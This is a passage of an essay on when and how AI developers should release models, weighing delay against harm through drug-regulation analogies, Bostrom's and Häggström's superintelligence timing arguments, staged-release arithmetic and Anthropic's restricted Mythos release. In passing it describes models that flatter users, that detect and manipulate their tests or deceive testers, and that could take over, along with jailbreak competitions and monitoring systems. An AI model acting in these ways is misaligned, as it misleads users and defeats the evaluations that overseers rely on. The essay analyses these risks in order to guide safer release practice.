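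The second point has some merit. When Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on medicines in 1959, he was mainly interested in high prices and extravagant advertising. He later added provisions, drafted by the FDA, to prevent another thalidomide disaster. Rules written in advance may guard against the wrong danger, and cautious rules have drawbacks too, as critics of slow drug approval point out. Requirements to monitor a product and report its faults are safer to adopt early, because they don't depend on correctly predicting what will go wrong.

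An industry can learn from other people's disasters before it has its own. Other software companies had shown the value of staged rollout years earlier, and CrowdStrike was already using it for its main program. It could have used it for threat updates too. Frontier developers can study all these cases, as well as their own smaller failures, such as the flattering update and the break-in at Hugging Face. The law of 1938 required the company to provide evidence that thalidomide was safe. Kelsey insisted on that evidence, and she didn't need proof of danger to refuse the drug.

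## Can the benefits of fast release justify the risks?

Frances Kelsey became famous because the drug she held back was thalidomide. If the drug had been safe and useful, her delay would have left some patients without it for a year, and few people would remember her.

Critics of slow drug approval have argued for decades that regulators are too cautious because the victims of a dangerous drug can often find out what hurt them, while the families of people who die waiting for a good drug may never learn that a treatment was on its way. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency later began approving some drugs for serious illnesses on early evidence, provided that the companies kept studying them.

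Delaying the release of an AI model can lead to deaths. If a new model would catch more cancers than the old one, or talk more people out of suicide, then during each extra month of testing some people will die whom the new model would have saved. A developer that counts only the harm its model might do leaves out the people it would have helped.

One reply is that harming people is worse than failing to help them. A developer has no general duty to give anyone a new model, but it does have a duty not to endanger them. An agency that bans a drug stops patients and doctors from doing something they have agreed on, while a developer that waits only withholds its own product. The argument about drug approval therefore counts more against government bans than against a developer's decision to wait. Still, a company that withheld a cure for a year to avoid a slight risk would deserve criticism.

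A fast release must also bring real benefits to justify its risks. OpenAI's October 2025 update seems to have improved ChatGPT's replies to people in a crisis, but an update six months earlier made the model worse by making it flatter users.

A developer can't assume that every month of earlier access benefits people. When people already have a fairly good model, delaying the next one deprives them only of the next model's improvements.

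### What can a developer learn only from real use?

OpenAI has long defended iterative deployment, its term for releasing gradually more capable models and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it argued that this also gives people and institutions time to adapt, and is better than releasing a very powerful system all at once.

Real use reveals faults that tests miss, as it did with the flattering update. Even Häggström, who opposes the race to build more powerful AI, notes that people kept discovering new capabilities in frontier models for many months after release. He takes this as evidence that testing doesn't work, while OpenAI takes it as a reason to release and watch closely. The fact they agree on doesn't by itself determine how fast developers should release models, and it doesn't excuse a developer for leaving users to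 find a fault that another week of testing would have found.

The argument about adaptation is strongest against secrecy. If a developer kept its models to itself for three years and then released the latest one, schools, banks and courts would have to adapt to three years of progress at once. Releasing each model soon after it is ready makes each change smaller. But it doesn't follow that the changes should come faster, since a school that needs a year to redesign its exams gets no help from four new models in that year.

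Defenders also need access to capable models. Suppose a model is very good at finding flaws in software, and attackers will have an equally good one in six months. If the owners of the software get the model today, they have six months to fix the flaws, but only two if the developer waits four months, so delay is clearly dangerous in this case. However, a developer can give defenders access without giving it to everyone, as Anthropic did with its own flaw-finding model. The drawback is that a short list of trusted organisations will leave out many hospitals and small firms that also need protecting.

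### When is waiting worth the cost?

Under a simple break-even rule, a delay is justified when the expected harm it avoids exceeds the benefits it loses. A developer should apply the rule to each additional week of delay, because the first week of testing usually achieves more than the tenth.

Suppose a new medical chatbot would save 20 more lives a week than the one people already use. There is a 50% chance that it has a fault that would kill 100 people before anyone noticed, and a week of testing has a 50% chance of finding the fault if it exists. The first week of testing has a 25% chance of preventing 100 deaths, which saves 25 lives on average, while 20 are lost by waiting, so the developer should test. If the testing finds nothing, the chance that the fault exists falls to one in three. A second week of testing would save only about 17 lives on average, while another 20 would be lost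 by waiting, so the developer should release the chatbot.

If the fault would kill 1,000 people instead of 100, the same reasoning tells the developer to wait for five clean weeks. How long to wait therefore depends on how bad the fault might be and what the tests have shown, and a fixed waiting period will be too long for some models and too short for others. (The example assumes that the developer knows all these numbers, which it never does.)

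Comparing totals also leaves out who gains and who loses. If the 20 people are users and the 100 are bystanders who get nothing from the chatbot, an ex post contractualist will object to the release much more strongly than if they all came from the same group. Some of the losses from delay fall on the developer, which may lose revenue or customers to a rival if it releases a month late. Those losses shouldn't count in the same way as a patient going without treatment.

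It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. A pupil who gets a tutor a month late can probably catch up, and a developer that has waited too long can still release the model, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded. When releasing too early and waiting too long seem about equally harmful, this favours waiting, because the developer can still release later and may learn something in the meantime. But deaths during a delay are also permanent, so this argument is weak when a model would save many lives.

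For some rare faults, a staged release can teach a developer most of what a full release would, with a small fraction of the harm. By the rule of three, a fault that harms one user in a million has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once among three million users, who are less than 0.4% of an audience of 800 million. On average, it would harm three people in that group, compared with 800 if everyone got the model at once and nobody stopped it.

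A developer can't learn everything from a limited release. Reliably detecting a fault that affects one user in 100 million would take 300 million users. A small group may also see a fault without recognising it, as happened with the flattering update. And schools won't rethink their exams if only 0.4% of pupils have a new chatbot. Developers need a wide release to learn how society adapts, but they can learn most of what they need to know about their own model's faults from a limited one.

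### Could preventing small failures lead to larger ones?

Some people worry that too much caution now will leave us unprepared for something worse later. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the most radical version of this idea in *AI Safety*. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks you for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't stop her from eventually falling, so she would die instead of breaking a few bones. They conclude that you should refuse to give it to her.

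Their argument about AI has the same structure:

1. AI will at some point suffer a safety failure, by which they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to go.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. If you expect an action to make things worse, you shouldn't do it.

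Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle in which a series of reasonable-looking steps seems to show that we shouldn't make AI safer, a conclusion that is very hard to believe. They don't think the argument applies to locking your door or sterilising surgical instruments, since neither makes burglars or scalpels more dangerous over time.

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a failure is certain. Suppose that AI's capacity for harm doubles every year, and a safety measure postpones the first failure by three years. The failure will be eight times as bad. But if the measure has a better than 7 in 8 chance of preventing the failure altogether, it still lowers the expected harm. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can ever be that good, because fallible people have to design and operate every safeguard, and each further step towards perfection is harder than the last. Even if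 safety keeps pace with danger on average, one brief lapse could be enough to cause a failure. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't show that a failure on this scale is inevitable.

A defender of fast release might say that small failures are useful because we learn from them. Cappelen and colleagues raise learning as an objection to their own argument. A climber who breaks her ankle may learn more than one who falls harmlessly, which could be a reason to let the first failure be a bad one. They reply that people and institutions may learn too slowly to keep up with AI. If learning is that slow, small failures won't teach us enough either. OpenAI's record supports both sides. It changed its launch process after the flattering update, but in 2026 it misread the warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face.

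The climber analogy is a poor argument for releasing models sooner, because a developer that waits keeps her close to the ground for longer. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say that the consequences of their argument could include a ban on certain kinds of AI research, depending on how seriously one takes it.

### How large a risk of catastrophe is acceptable?

Häggström is concerned with releases that might kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the failure. The possible harm of such a release is many times greater than its intended benefit. He compares it with the taxi driver's plan to jump the opening bridge, taking a 1% risk of death to save five minutes. The comparison is inexact because nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, and because a model might do far more good than saving five minutes but might also kill eight billion people instead of four. Häggström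 thinks these differences call for even more restraint.

Häggström's historical precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear weapon. Some Manhattan Project physicists had wondered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them looked into it and found this very unlikely, but their written report, dated 1946, ended by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of experiments made further work "highly desirable". Häggström sees the same attitude in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. The report said that the model was probably not yet capable of copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and that further research was needed, but OpenAI released it anyway.

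We now know that a nuclear explosion could not have ignited the atmosphere, but the people in charge didn't know that at the time, so the outcome doesn't show that they were right to go ahead. AI developers may be in a worse position to judge their risks. The physicists could at least calculate how much energy an explosion would release and how fast the air would lose it, but nobody can do a similar calculation for whether an AI system will turn against people.

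Zero risk is impossible, so a limit has to be set somewhere. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He put his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström gives no figure for his own, but says it is well below the present risk, which he estimates to be in double-digit percentages.

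He also warns against applying such a figure to each release separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it is presumably acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's. If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the chance of surviving *n* releases is 0.98^*n*.

| Releases | Chance that humanity survives them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 35 | 49% |
| 100 | 13% |

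If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, extinction is more likely than survival after 35 releases. To keep the total risk at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700. At 2% per release, the total risk can be lower if the risks aren't independent. For example, if there is a 2% chance that all models of a certain kind are lethal and a 98% chance that none are, the risk after 35 releases is still 2%. Surviving the early releases would then be good evidence that the later ones are safe. But developers keep making their models more capable, so the safety of the tenth model is only weak evidence for the safety of the thirty-fifth.

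Häggström does not rest his case on tiny probabilities. If a model had a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, which seems far too many for a single product. Counting the 10^16 people who might live on Earth in future raises the expected toll to 10 billion. With the largest estimates of how many people could ever live, even a probability of 10^−30 gives an expected toll in the trillions. The same reasoning would rule out crossing the road, which has some minute chance of setting off a world war. Philosophers disagree about whether to trust such calculations, which resemble Pascal's wager. Häggström takes them seriously but doesn't treat them as decisive, and he doesn't need them if the risk really is above 10%.

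Many people will dispute that estimate. Häggström replies that developers should have to show, before release, that the risk is small. This is reasonable, because they create the risk and have the best access to the evidence. But he also thinks no current test can show it. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be able to deceive its testers, so they can trust the results only if they already know that the model is honest. If he is right, his standard rules out any release that might be catastrophic until someone invents better methods, which is close to what he wants. But someone who thinks current models pose almost no risk of extinction will ask why developers should have to prove that their models are not dangerous.

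### Is superintelligence worth the gamble?

Suppose someone in the taxi is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. Jumping the bridge might then be the right decision. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sees humanity's position in roughly this way. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The condition is ageing and disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find cures. His conclusion surprised many people because he had done much to draw attention to the risk of extinction from AI.

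His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine lowers everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of disaster, launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives instead of more than a thousand, the limit would fall to 33%.

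Bostrom models how long to delay a launch while researchers make the technology safer. In his model, about 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk of disaster is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting one year lowers it by two percentage points. But four-fifths of the people who die in that year would have survived an immediate launch, and they make up about 2% of the population. The benefit and harm of waiting a year are therefore nearly equal, and the best choice under these assumptions is to wait about eight months.

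More exactly, let *p* be the initial risk, *m* the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), *M* the much lower rate afterwards (about 0.0007) and *r* the rate at which the risk shrinks. The best time to launch is

*t = (1/r) × ln[p × (m + r) / (m − M)]*

and if this comes out negative, the best time is now. The discussion version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waiting times, among others.

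| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the model, the optimal wait before launch is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research achieves almost nothing, there is little point in waiting for it, and if it works very fast, a short wait is enough. Even at moderate rates, the optimal launch date can come while the risk is still enormous. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, it comes after 9.4 years, when there is still a 19% chance that everyone dies.

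The results depend heavily on how people value the future. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, caring 3% less about each successive year raises the best wait from zero to 29 years. If we also assume that life after superintelligence will be twice as good as life now, the best wait falls back to zero. A model whose results can change by decades when one assumption changes gives little guidance on when to act, even though Bostrom describes most of the recommended delays as modest.

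Bostrom's more elaborate models give a result that seems more robust. Researchers will probably learn fastest once they have the actual system to study, so a pause then improves safety more than an equally long pause earlier. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system becomes available in five years and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. If today's risk is 20%, the best pause once the system is available is under four months, and if it is 50%, about 16 months. When he adds safety tests, the best launch date depends on the test results. As with the medical chatbot, the developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

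Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from speed, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early and discredit later warnings, drive the work into secret military projects, or become permanent. He thinks the least dangerous pause is one in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, although that lead may be only a few months if its rivals won't wait. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

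### Whose lives and wishes count?

Bostrom's calculation counts only the length and quality of life of people alive now. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, replies that most people want other things as well. Many care about future generations, and he suspects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. Jan Kulveit made a similar point about Bostrom's surgery analogy in a discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong. A patient normally decides whether to have an operation, and may have reasons that no calculation of life expectancy includes.

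Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, though it may be part of a more complicated view. He added that people may prefer a later launch if they want their children to be safe, or an earlier one if they want their parents to live. The limited evidence available suggests that the public leans towards caution. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

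Counting only existing people makes a very large difference to the result. Suppose we care instead about humanity's survival, and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of wiping humanity out each year. The expected loss from each year of waiting is then 0.1% instead of 2.5%. If the initial risk from AI is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same kind of calculation gives an optimal wait of about 38 years instead of 9.4, and a risk at launch of about 1% instead of 19%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighed AI against other threats to humanity in this way and was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept risks of a few percent. Concern for humanity's survival can therefore justify some risk, but far less than Bostrom's model accepts in most cases.

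Even among existing people, average life expectancy can rise while most of them die. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of people who die. A procedure that killed 90% of people, chosen at random, and let the rest live for 1,400 years would raise everyone's life expectancy from 40 years to 140. Under the simple model it should therefore go ahead, and the same is true under ex ante contractualism if only each person's prospects beforehand count, but almost nobody would otherwise recommend it. Bostrom's later models reduce this problem by assuming that each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, but they don't eliminate it.

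Other commenters on LessWrong questioned the list of possible outcomes. Superintelligence might leave people alive in conditions worse than death, for example if a few people used it to dominate everyone else. Superintelligence may also not be the only way to extend lives. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In one of his scenarios, with an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years if the death rate stays at its present level, 6.3 years if it falls sharply without superintelligence, and nearly 15 years if people also discount the future less.

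### Do these arguments apply to an ordinary release?

Bostrom and Häggström both discuss whether to build superintelligence as well as when to release it, so their arguments offer limited guidance to the developer of a new chatbot.

The 170,000 deaths a day are a reason to hurry a release only if delaying it also delays the cures, and usually it would delay them only slightly. A developer can use a model in its own research while it tests whether the public should have it, although it may earn less and learn less from users in the meantime. If a month's wait before release slows medical progress by a day, the wait adds only one day's worth of those deaths. Someone who accepts every number in Bostrom's paper could therefore still favour long tests before public release. Bostrom himself advises pausing when a powerful system exists but has not been widely deployed, which is when a duty of care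 at release applies.

Bostrom and Häggström would still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, an initial risk of 1% is low enough to justify launching as soon as possible. With eight billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million deaths on average, and no regulator would approve a drug or an aircraft with that risk. Bostrom could reply that no drug or aircraft offers everyone another thousand years of life. But a developer that relies on this reply needs good evidence that its own system will speed up progress toward such long lives, and building a better chatbot does not provide that evidence.

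Häggström's argument has the opposite limitation. If a model might take over the world, it could do so during testing or internal use, so keeping it from the public removes only part of the danger. The developer should ask whether to train such a model in the first place, because even a careful decision about release comes too late.

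## What does a careful release consist of?

If a model is not capable of taking over the world, a careful release decision can still prevent much of the harm it might do. Any developer can call itself careful, so the duty of care should consist of practices that outsiders can check. These practices are the developer's release discipline: the tests, waiting periods, stopping rules and ways to reverse a release that it binds itself to. Anthropic published the first policy of this kind for frontier AI in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI.

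| Practice | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Set the acceptable risk | The developer published its limit before it ran the tests |
| Test foreseeable use and misuse | It published the uses it tested and the failures it found |
| Let outsiders test | They chose their own methods, had enough time and could publish |
| Let dissenting testers stop a launch | They could start a hold, and executives could end it only with written reasons |
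| Release in stages | It fixed the size and length of each stage in advance |
| Monitor | It can show how quickly it would notice a given fault |
| Reverse | It has practised restoring the old version and timed it |
| Report | It published failures and broken commitments by a fixed deadline |

### How much risk is acceptable?

A careful developer sets a limit on acceptable risk before seeing the test results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever it found. Older industries set their limits in advance, usually as a probability of harm. Ziosi and colleagues give two examples in their 2026 review of open problems in frontier AI risk management. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per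 year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

A chatbot's developer can't simply copy these numbers. If 800 million people each used a chatbot for an hour a week, one fatal failure in a billion hours would mean a death about every nine days. But the developer could state a limit in the same form, such as a maximum share of conversations with suicidal users in which the model gives dangerous advice.

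Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds. For example, Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds measure what a model can do, not how likely harm is, which also depends on safeguards and on how many people want to attack. Capability thresholds are still a reasonable starting point for dangers with no track record, since nobody has the data to estimate their probability.

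Developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from what is already available. But each release can raise the baseline for the next. If each release is 10% riskier than the last, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, even though no single step looked serious. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent group of trustees, to approve any decision that relies heavily on an argument from marginal risk. Otherwise, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide.

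The limits developers publish are often vague. OpenAI says it won't deploy very capable models until it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. That is honest, but it lets the company set the standard after the tests.

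Anthropic's original policy was more precise and set deadlines, so the company could tell when it had broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

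A limit also needs a safety margin. If a developer will accept at most one failure in 10,000 conversations, it shouldn't release a model when its best estimate of the failure rate is one in 11,000, because the estimate could easily be wrong. The European Union's code of practice calls for such margins, but Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often leave them out.

### Who should test the model, and who can stop the launch?

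Most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Engineers in other industries have methods for this, such as starting from a harm and working backwards to its possible causes, or taking each part of a design and asking what would happen if it did too much, too little or nothing at all. Many current tests cover only short exchanges, but a developer that started from a teenager's suicide would soon see that it also needs to test conversations that last months.

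Testers should also have the same advantages as the model's eventual users. Ziosi and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes allow a model fewer attempts, less computing power or weaker tools than people will later give it. Safeguards tend to work less well in languages with little training data. Even thorough testing leaves gaps. In one public competition, participants produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies. The developer should therefore publish what it tested and what it didn't.

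More tests of the same kind won't help if the model can detect them. Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, a pass is weaker evidence than it seems, though a failure still indicates a problem. Comparing test results with the model's behaviour in early use would help reveal this difference, which is another reason to start with a small release.

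Outside testers are more likely to look for what the developer would rather not find, if they are independent. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, decided what to examine and could sometimes veto publication. Researchers have proposed paying assessors from a common fund, having a regulator assign them in rotation, and giving them a legal right to publish. Assessors also need access to more than the model's answers, because tests of answers alone miss some risks. But deeper access makes the model easier to steal, and nobody has settled how to balance access against security.

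Anthropic has fairly strict rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company, get 30 days to comment and may publish their criticisms. However, Anthropic promises a review only when a model could largely automate AI research and the company has cut important information from the public report, or when the trust asks for one. Reviewers also comment after the executives have approved the report, so they can't delay a release, though their criticisms can embarrass the company.

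People inside the company may see a problem first, so a developer needs some way to make their concerns hard to overlook. OpenAI launched the flattering GPT-4o update although some of its own testers had doubts. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found people in Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures while overlooking "uncomfortable knowledge" before the Fukushima disaster of 2011.

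Anthropic lets its staff report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and shares complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. These protections are useful, but if nobody has broken a rule, a tester who thinks a model is subtly worse can still only try to persuade the people in charge.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stronger rule that OpenAI has for its own research. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company expects the teams on call to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A launch could work similarly. A tester's objection might hold the release for two days unless executives gave the board written reasons for going ahead sooner. If nine objections in ten were mistaken, the company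 would lose 20 days for each real fault it caught, which is very little if the model encourages suicide but too much if its writing style is clumsy.

### How much harm does a staged release prevent?

Suppose that *N* people have a new model and that a fault harms a fraction *p* of them each day. The developer notices after *K* cases and takes another *L* days to undo the release. The total number of cases is

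*K + N × p × L*

Suppose a fault harms one user in 100,000 a day, the developer notices after 1,000 cases, and undoing the release takes three days. If all 500 million users get the model at once, the fault harms 5,000 people a day. The developer notices in about five hours, but the fault harms another 15,000 people before the release is undone, for a total of 16,000.

If only 1% of users get the model at first, the fault harms 50 people a day. The developer takes 20 days to notice the fault and three more to undo the release, so 1,150 people are harmed, 93% fewer than if all users had got the model at once.

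In both the small and the full release, 1,000 people come to harm before the developer notices the fault. Staging reduces only the harm between noticing the fault and undoing it, so a small release and good monitoring work best together. If the developer noticed after 100 cases instead of 1,000, the number of people harmed would fall from 1,150 to 250 in the small release, but only from 16,000 to 15,100 in the full one.

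With a first stage of 1%, the other 99% of users wait 20 days for a model that may be perfectly good. With a first stage of 10%, the developer would notice the fault in two days, but there would be 2,500 cases in total, 1,350 more than with a 1% stage. If only one update in 50 had such a fault, the larger stage would lead to 27 extra cases per update on average and would save 18 days of waiting. Which is better depends on how serious the harm is and how much the update improves people's lives.

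A staged release doesn't help with every fault. The table shows what happens if the developer gives the model to 1% of users for 20 days and then, if it has noticed no faults, to everyone.

| Fault | Cases if everyone gets it at once | Cases if 1% get it for 20 days first |
|---|---|---|
| Harms 1 user in 100,000 a day | 16,000 | 1,150 |
| Is 100 times rarer | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| Starts to harm people only after 30 days of use | 16,000 | 16,000 |
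| Harms only teenagers, and none are in the first stage | 16,000 | 16,000 |

The rarer fault harms about ten people during the first stage, too few for the developer to notice. It then spreads to everyone, and the total ends up the same as without staging. Waiting for 1,000 cases in the first stage would take more than five years. (The rule of three gives a similar warning about how many users it takes to rule out a rare fault.)

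If the fault takes 30 days to appear, the first stage ends before anyone comes to harm. The early users start to suffer on day 30, and the developer reaches 1,000 cases on day 50. By then everyone else has had the model for 30 days, so 15,000 more people come to harm while the developer is undoing the release. With a first stage of 50 days, the developer would have caught the fault after 1,150 cases. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may well be this kind of harm, so a short trial is poorly suited to detecting it.

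In the last row, the fault harms one in 1,000 of the 5 million teenagers who use the chatbot each day. If the first stage includes only adults, it will not reveal the fault, however long it lasts. A random 1% of users would include about 50,000 teenagers, and the total would again be 1,150.

This conflicts with consent. Volunteers have agreed to try something new, but they are probably more confident with technology than the average user and less likely to be in a crisis. A developer could start with volunteers and then move to a small random sample, telling those users that the model is new and letting them keep the old one. Some would switch back, making the sample less random, but giving people a choice seems worth that.

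All these figures depend on the developer recognising a case when it sees one, and flattery is harder to recognise than a crash like CrowdStrike's.

### What if nobody can recall the model?

With open weights, *L* has no limit. The developer can publish a corrected version, but the fault keeps harming people as long as anyone uses the original. Staging the release on the developer's own service first can still help. In the example above, a company that hosted the model for 1% of users would notice the fault after 1,000 cases and could fix the weights before posting them.

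A hosted stage can't show what people will do once they have the weights and can remove the safeguards. Before releasing the weights, the developer has to remove the safeguards itself, by retraining the model to comply with harmful requests, and then measure how dangerous the model is. It should apply its risk limit to that version, with a wide margin for the better tools people will attach to the model in later years.

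The safest approach is to keep the model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the training data. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering can leave a model with lasting gaps in its knowledge of complex subjects in science and engineering. Filtering works less well for simple tendencies such as abusive language. Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning, but a little more training can often restore it. An open-weight developer therefore has to make some safety decisions before training starts, while the developer of a hosted model can leave more of them until later.

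### How should a developer watch, reverse and report?

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI describes a system for its internal research in which detectors inspect the model's activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches. Monitoring can also intrude on people's privacy. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most powerful models for 30 days, including that of business customers, so that it can catch attacks spread over many requests. It says that it won't train models on this data and that it logs every time an employee looks at it. A law firm might still reasonably prefer a model whose developer doesn't keep customers' traffic at all.

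Conversations rarely show what happens to users afterwards, and public databases of AI incidents don't fill this gap, because they rely largely on voluntary reports. Ziosi and colleagues warn that these reports may reflect how much attention incidents attract more than how common or severe they are. A developer could learn more by asking a sample of willing users, several months later, how they are doing, though people who have come to serious harm are the least likely to answer.

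A developer that discovered a fault in how a model handles one subject could reverse the release for that subject alone, by sending those requests to an older model. Anthropic already routes some requests this way. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 about a sensitive topic in cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a separate AI system called a classifier detects the request and passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it tells the user each time. A developer can also withdraw a model completely. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026 after an order from the US government, and apologised to its customers for the disruption.

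Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months that explains whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and describes any notable departures from its announced safeguards. OpenAI publishes its findings with each frontier release. It says its safety advisers base their recommendations on one report about what the model can do and another about how well the safeguards work. Outsiders can check the published reports for gaps and contradictions, but mostly have to trust the companies about what happened.

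### Did Anthropic hold back its Mythos models fairly?

The main recent example of a developer restricting a release to prevent harm began on 7 April 2026. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier and Lie, 2026) reports that Mythos turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model had managed two.

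Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. It also offered up to $100 million of free use. By June the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. The company expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, so defenders had limited time to make repairs.

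This is a different kind of staged release from the one in the calculation. A developer looking for faults in its model needs a first group that resembles its users as a whole. Anthropic wanted to protect other people's software, so it made sense to choose organisations by how many people depend on them. It estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack on that partner alone could affect more than 100 million people.

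On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either. By 9 June it had released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, saying that its safeguards were now robust enough. Outside testers had found no universal jailbreak, although Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. The safeguards may well have been nearly finished on 2 June, but Anthropic had not published a standard they had to meet, so outsiders could not tell what had changed in a week.

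Anthropic has kept this division between a guarded model for everyone and a less restricted one for a few. Its September *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals. By the November release of *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

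Schneier thinks Anthropic was trying to act responsibly but objects that a private company decided whose systems to defend first. Language models do best on software like the code they learned from, which includes the major browsers and operating systems. Medical devices, regional banks and industrial controls often run on less familiar code. An attacker who knew one of those fields well could supply the expertise the model lacked, and there might be nobody among those given access first who was looking for the same flaws. Schneier wants wider access for academic researchers and specialists, which would help, though each new user creates another opportunity for theft or misuse.

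He also complains that Anthropic didn't say how often Mythos reported flaws that weren't there. Without that figure, outsiders can't judge how dangerous the model was or whether the restriction was necessary. The security company Aisle reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. This suggests that holding Mythos back achieved less than it seemed to, although recognising a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it first.

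Scorah and Petras (2026), in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos*, object that Anthropic consulted large companies but no labour unions, civil-society groups or organisations that hold AI developers to account. European regulators also seem to have had little part in the discussions, according to the law firm CMS's analysis, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Labour unions didn't need the model itself, because they can't repair operating systems, but outside groups could have helped decide which services most needed protection and checked that Anthropic wasn't simply favouring good customers.

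Organisations that were left out also had a reason to look elsewhere. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos* reports that OpenAI and Mistral were offering their own equivalents to organisations such as European banks. On balance, the decision to hold Mythos back seems right, since the partners found thousands of serious flaws. Anthropic's choice of partners is harder to defend, because the company published little that would let anyone assess it.

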